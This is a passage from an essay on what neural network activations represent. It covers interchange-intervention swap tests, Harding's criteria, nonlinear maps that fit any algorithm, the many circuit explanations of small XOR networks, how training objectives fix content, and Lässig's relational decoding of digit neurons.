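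Each set of variables is a one-to-one relabelling of the other, so both have the same mutual information with the pictures. But overwriting B₁ in the first circuit changes the output, while overwriting D₁ in the second doesn't, because the second circuit's output depends only on D₂.

This result depends on which swaps the researcher allows. The researcher could convert D₁ and D₂ into B₁ and B₂, overwrite B₁, and convert back. Both parts of the second circuit would then change together, and its answer would match the first algorithm's every time. A rotation can't perform this conversion because it involves multiplying two variables, like the conversion between "black" and "mine" in Othello.

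### Harding's criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

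In one of her examples, a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". It may have done so because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To evaluate this explanation, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent parts of speech, and to misrepresent one here.

A probe that succeeds on new examples is enough to show that the activations carry information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, Harding suggests altering the activations so that they carry less of it but are otherwise unchanged, then checking whether the network performs worse. This is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers use the information. She therefore requires the alteration to reduce the information available to every plausible probe, and provisionally suggests that plausible probes are linear and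 no larger than necessary. A second difficulty is that the same activations carry information about other properties, such as sentence structure. If the alteration removes some of that too, the network might perform worse for that reason instead.

Harding counts a representation as incorrect if it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property the input lacks. This usually makes the output worse at the task, where a task is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. Like Shea, Harding uses success and failure at a task to help explain why something is an error, but Harding stipulates the task instead of looking for one that the network has independently of human interpretation.

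Yetman objects that claims about representation become less general, and so less useful in explanations, if representation is relative to a task. For example, if the same activations help a model both translate and answer questions, we may want one account of what they represent. He leaves out the third criterion because he argues that representation and misrepresentation don't by themselves explain success and failure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* considers the third criterion redundant for its own purposes.

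But without a standard for error, swaps lead back to the disjunction problem. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares pairs correctly, except that it treats one pair of different pictures as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair, but we could replace B₂ with B₂*, meaning "the same, or that particular pair". The new algorithm fits the network perfectly, and on this description the network made no mistake about the pair.

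Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm anyway. It may be more useful for prediction, or a larger system that contains the network may treat the response as an error and tend to correct it. They accept that these intermediate states seem able to misrepresent only if we give priority to an algorithm that may fit less well. Swap accuracy can't justify that priority, because it is higher for B₂*.

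### When the map can take any form

The rotation in a swap test is one kind of map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the map to be arbitrarily complicated, as long as it is reversible. They proved that, under certain assumptions, any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for that task on every swap of the kind described above.

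The proof's main assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. A complicated enough map can then treat each input separately. For every combination of a base and a source, it can assign activations that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts. This requires each layer to have some activations that lead to each possible output. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

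The experiments compared rotations with nonlinear maps, which were themselves neural networks. One experiment used a small network trained to compare two pairs. With rotations, accuracy for the two-step algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the variables were easier to find earlier in the network. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. A nonlinear map even achieved more than 80% accuracy in untrained networks with random weights.

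They also studied Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has an intermediate variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with nonlinear maps, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size almost perfectly. Those models couldn't do the task, so the map must have supplied much of the computation.

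The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map. For another algorithm, which copies the first picture and compares everything in one later step, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small. In the language task, the maps also failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, which suggests that they depended on the particular names. Researchers can use this test to detect some maps that perform too much of the computation themselves.

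### Many explanations of one small network

Non-uniqueness can also arise without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler steps compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

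They first searched the network for circuits, which are parts that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps that together compute XOR, and found an average of about 536 per circuit.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is the sum of two inputs, A and B, each of which is either 0 or 1. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "A or B". If we count only activations above 1.5, it computes "A and B". Both descriptions are accurate, and we choose the threshold.

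Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons whose activations matched an algorithm's steps on every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. These matches used groups of neurons without any rotation, so restricting researchers to linear maps would not have excluded them.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons for each.

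These counts probably overstate the disagreement. A network may compute the same thing in two places, so two circuits that each work alone can both be real. A neuron can also carry information about both "A or B" and "A and B". Méloux and colleagues still call the explanations incompatible, because they describe different steps or routes by which the network reaches its answer.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to large models. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers. They couldn't search the earlier layers, so they could conclude only that the whole network, if it has any circuits, has at least that many.

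### Which maps to allow

An obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. They agree that this may be sensible if there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. But a swap test restricted to linear maps relies on that assumption, so it can't establish it. In the largest Pythia model they studied, the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance during training, whereas a large nonlinear map was almost perfectly accurate throughout. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests linear encoding but say they can't formally justify that conclusion.

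Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm even if the map between the two is strange, because the map still shows how to control the network in the ways the algorithm describes. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases.

Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she does the task by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, whatever state corresponds to B₂ represents sameness only for a limited range of stimuli. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which using linear maps to find an algorithm's variables in language models helped predict how the models would behave on variants of a task, such as the same question about prices in a different currency.

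Prediction is a better reason for restricting maps than a general preference for linear ones, since a map that has memorised its training examples will fail on new inputs. But it can only distinguish between algorithms that make different predictions, and a swap test concerns the role of B₂ inside the network. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. B₂ represents sameness of expression if the last two inputs represent whether each face is smiling, but sameness of curvature if they represent whether each mouth curves upwards. When smiling and upward curvature always occur together, every swap gives the same result on either assumption, so something other than the swaps must determine what the inputs represent.

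### What training selects

The network's history might help determine what its features represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlations between a model's activations and the world can't determine content, because of the disjunction problem, and they consider functions as a remedy. They discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact copy of a person. If content comes from evolutionary history, Swampman's thoughts are about nothing, although he behaves just like the original. Language models haven't evolved either, so on this view their states would also lack content. Landau and Keren favour Shea's view that learning can also give a system functions, so Swampman's states would gain content once he began to learn from feedback.

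A similar case would arise for networks if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model. Every probe and every swap would give the same results for both networks, but on a history-based theory only the trained one would represent anything. On such a theory, complete access to a network's present state would therefore not settle what its features represent. However, researchers can keep a full record of a network's training, whereas nobody can observe what a frog's ancestors caught.

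Harding points out that an explicit objective makes a network's function easier to state than an animal's. Most language models begin with next-token prediction. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The network gives each possible next token w a probability p(w), and training lowers a quantity called the loss. If w follows a given opening in a fraction q(w) of the training texts, the average loss for that opening is

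$$L = -\sum_w q(w)\,\log_2 p(w)$$

which is lowest when p(w) = q(w) for every token. Suppose that, after some opening about how much of their brains people use, 60% of texts continue with the popular falsehood "10%" and 40% with "all". A network that gives these continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.97 bits. One that gives the falsehood a probability of only 0.01, because it is false, has a loss of 3.99 bits. For the network's output, then, the standard of success is what people write. This fits the argument of Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, that these models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production and not, directly, the world.

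Features inside the network could still concern the world. Suppose scientists always give the true answer and other writers often give the popular one. A network could predict both well by tracking what is true and who is writing. But tracking what scientists tend to write, instead of what is true, would lower the loss by the same amount, because the scientists are always right. Martínez found the same difficulty with the fitness benefits of detecting peaches. Shea's theory seems to favour "what scientists write", since truth helps with prediction only by affecting the text.

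A similar question arises for the Othello network, even though its internal map of the board looks like a clear case of representing a world. A list of legal moves determines the state of every tile, so "this tile is mine" and "the moves so far imply that this tile is mine" agree in every game. They would differ if someone secretly turned over a disc on a real board, but the network learned only from lists of moves. Its training objective therefore gives no basis for deciding whether the network would then be misrepresenting the board or correctly representing what the moves imply.

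Later training can make a model's success depend more directly on the world. Harding discusses a proposal by Mollo and Millière that the methods used to tune language models encourage them to perform tasks that involve the world. For example, if a program rewards a model for writing code that runs, success depends on more than resembling other text. If people reward answers they believe are true, a common misconception can still earn a reward. A model trained in several stages has also had several objectives. Harding notes that this makes it harder to say which functions the model has, as does the ability of models to pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt.

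### Relations between features

A feature's content may depend on its relations to the other features in the network. Researchers have found that large models trained on different data often organise their inputs in similar ways, and some conclude that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that similarity between two models doesn't show what the states of either one represent, or which states are errors. They also cite a 2026 study in which correcting for the greater number of chance matches in larger models removed much of the reported similarity.

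Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested whether relations could identify particular neurons. He argues that if conscious experience depends only on the state of a brain, that state must determine what it represents without an outside interpreter. He trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each digit, then scrambled the order of these neurons and tried to work out which digit each one represented.

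For each network, he measured the similarity between every pair of output neurons' weights from the previous layer, which gave a 10 × 10 table. He averaged the tables from five reference networks in which he knew each neuron's digit. For a scrambled network, he tried all 3,628,800 orders of the ten neurons and chose the one whose table was closest to this average.

| Training | Output neurons identified correctly |
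|---|---|
| Standard | 38% |
| With dropout | 100% |
| None (random weights) | 12% |

Guessing would give 10%. Dropout switches off some neurons at random during training, here 20% of those in the hidden layers. The method also worked well when the reference networks' hidden layers differed in size from those of the scrambled networks. But it needed the whole pattern of relations. With only two output neurons, it did no better than chance, because the similarity between them is the same in both directions and so can't be used to tell them apart.

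The result for dropout is impressive, since the method uses no images and doesn't observe the scrambled network's behaviour. But Lässig acknowledges that the measured ambiguity is relative to a context, which includes the kind of network, the dataset and what the decoder is meant to identify. The candidate meanings were the ten digits, and the reference networks came with the right labels. He replies that one can infer part of this context from the weights too. In 99.8% of cases, a second decoder could tell whether a network with dropout had learned digits or items of clothing. That decoder also learned from labelled examples, and there were only two possible datasets.

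The difference in scores between networks trained with and without dropout is another reason to doubt that the method measures content. Both recognised digits about equally well, and their output neurons had the same task, so it would be odd to say that the neuron for 4 has a less definite meaning in a network trained without dropout. The lower score shows that the similarities in such networks don't clearly separate the correct order from the alternatives.

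The method also cannot distinguish between candidates that occupy the same place in the pattern. During training, the neuron for 4 learned to respond to images labeled "4". It might represent that the writer meant a 4, that the image has the shape of a 4, or that the people who made the dataset would call it a 4. If someone writes a 9 that looks like a 4 and the neuron responds, the response is an error on the first description and correct on the second, even though the weights and the table of similarities are the same on both.
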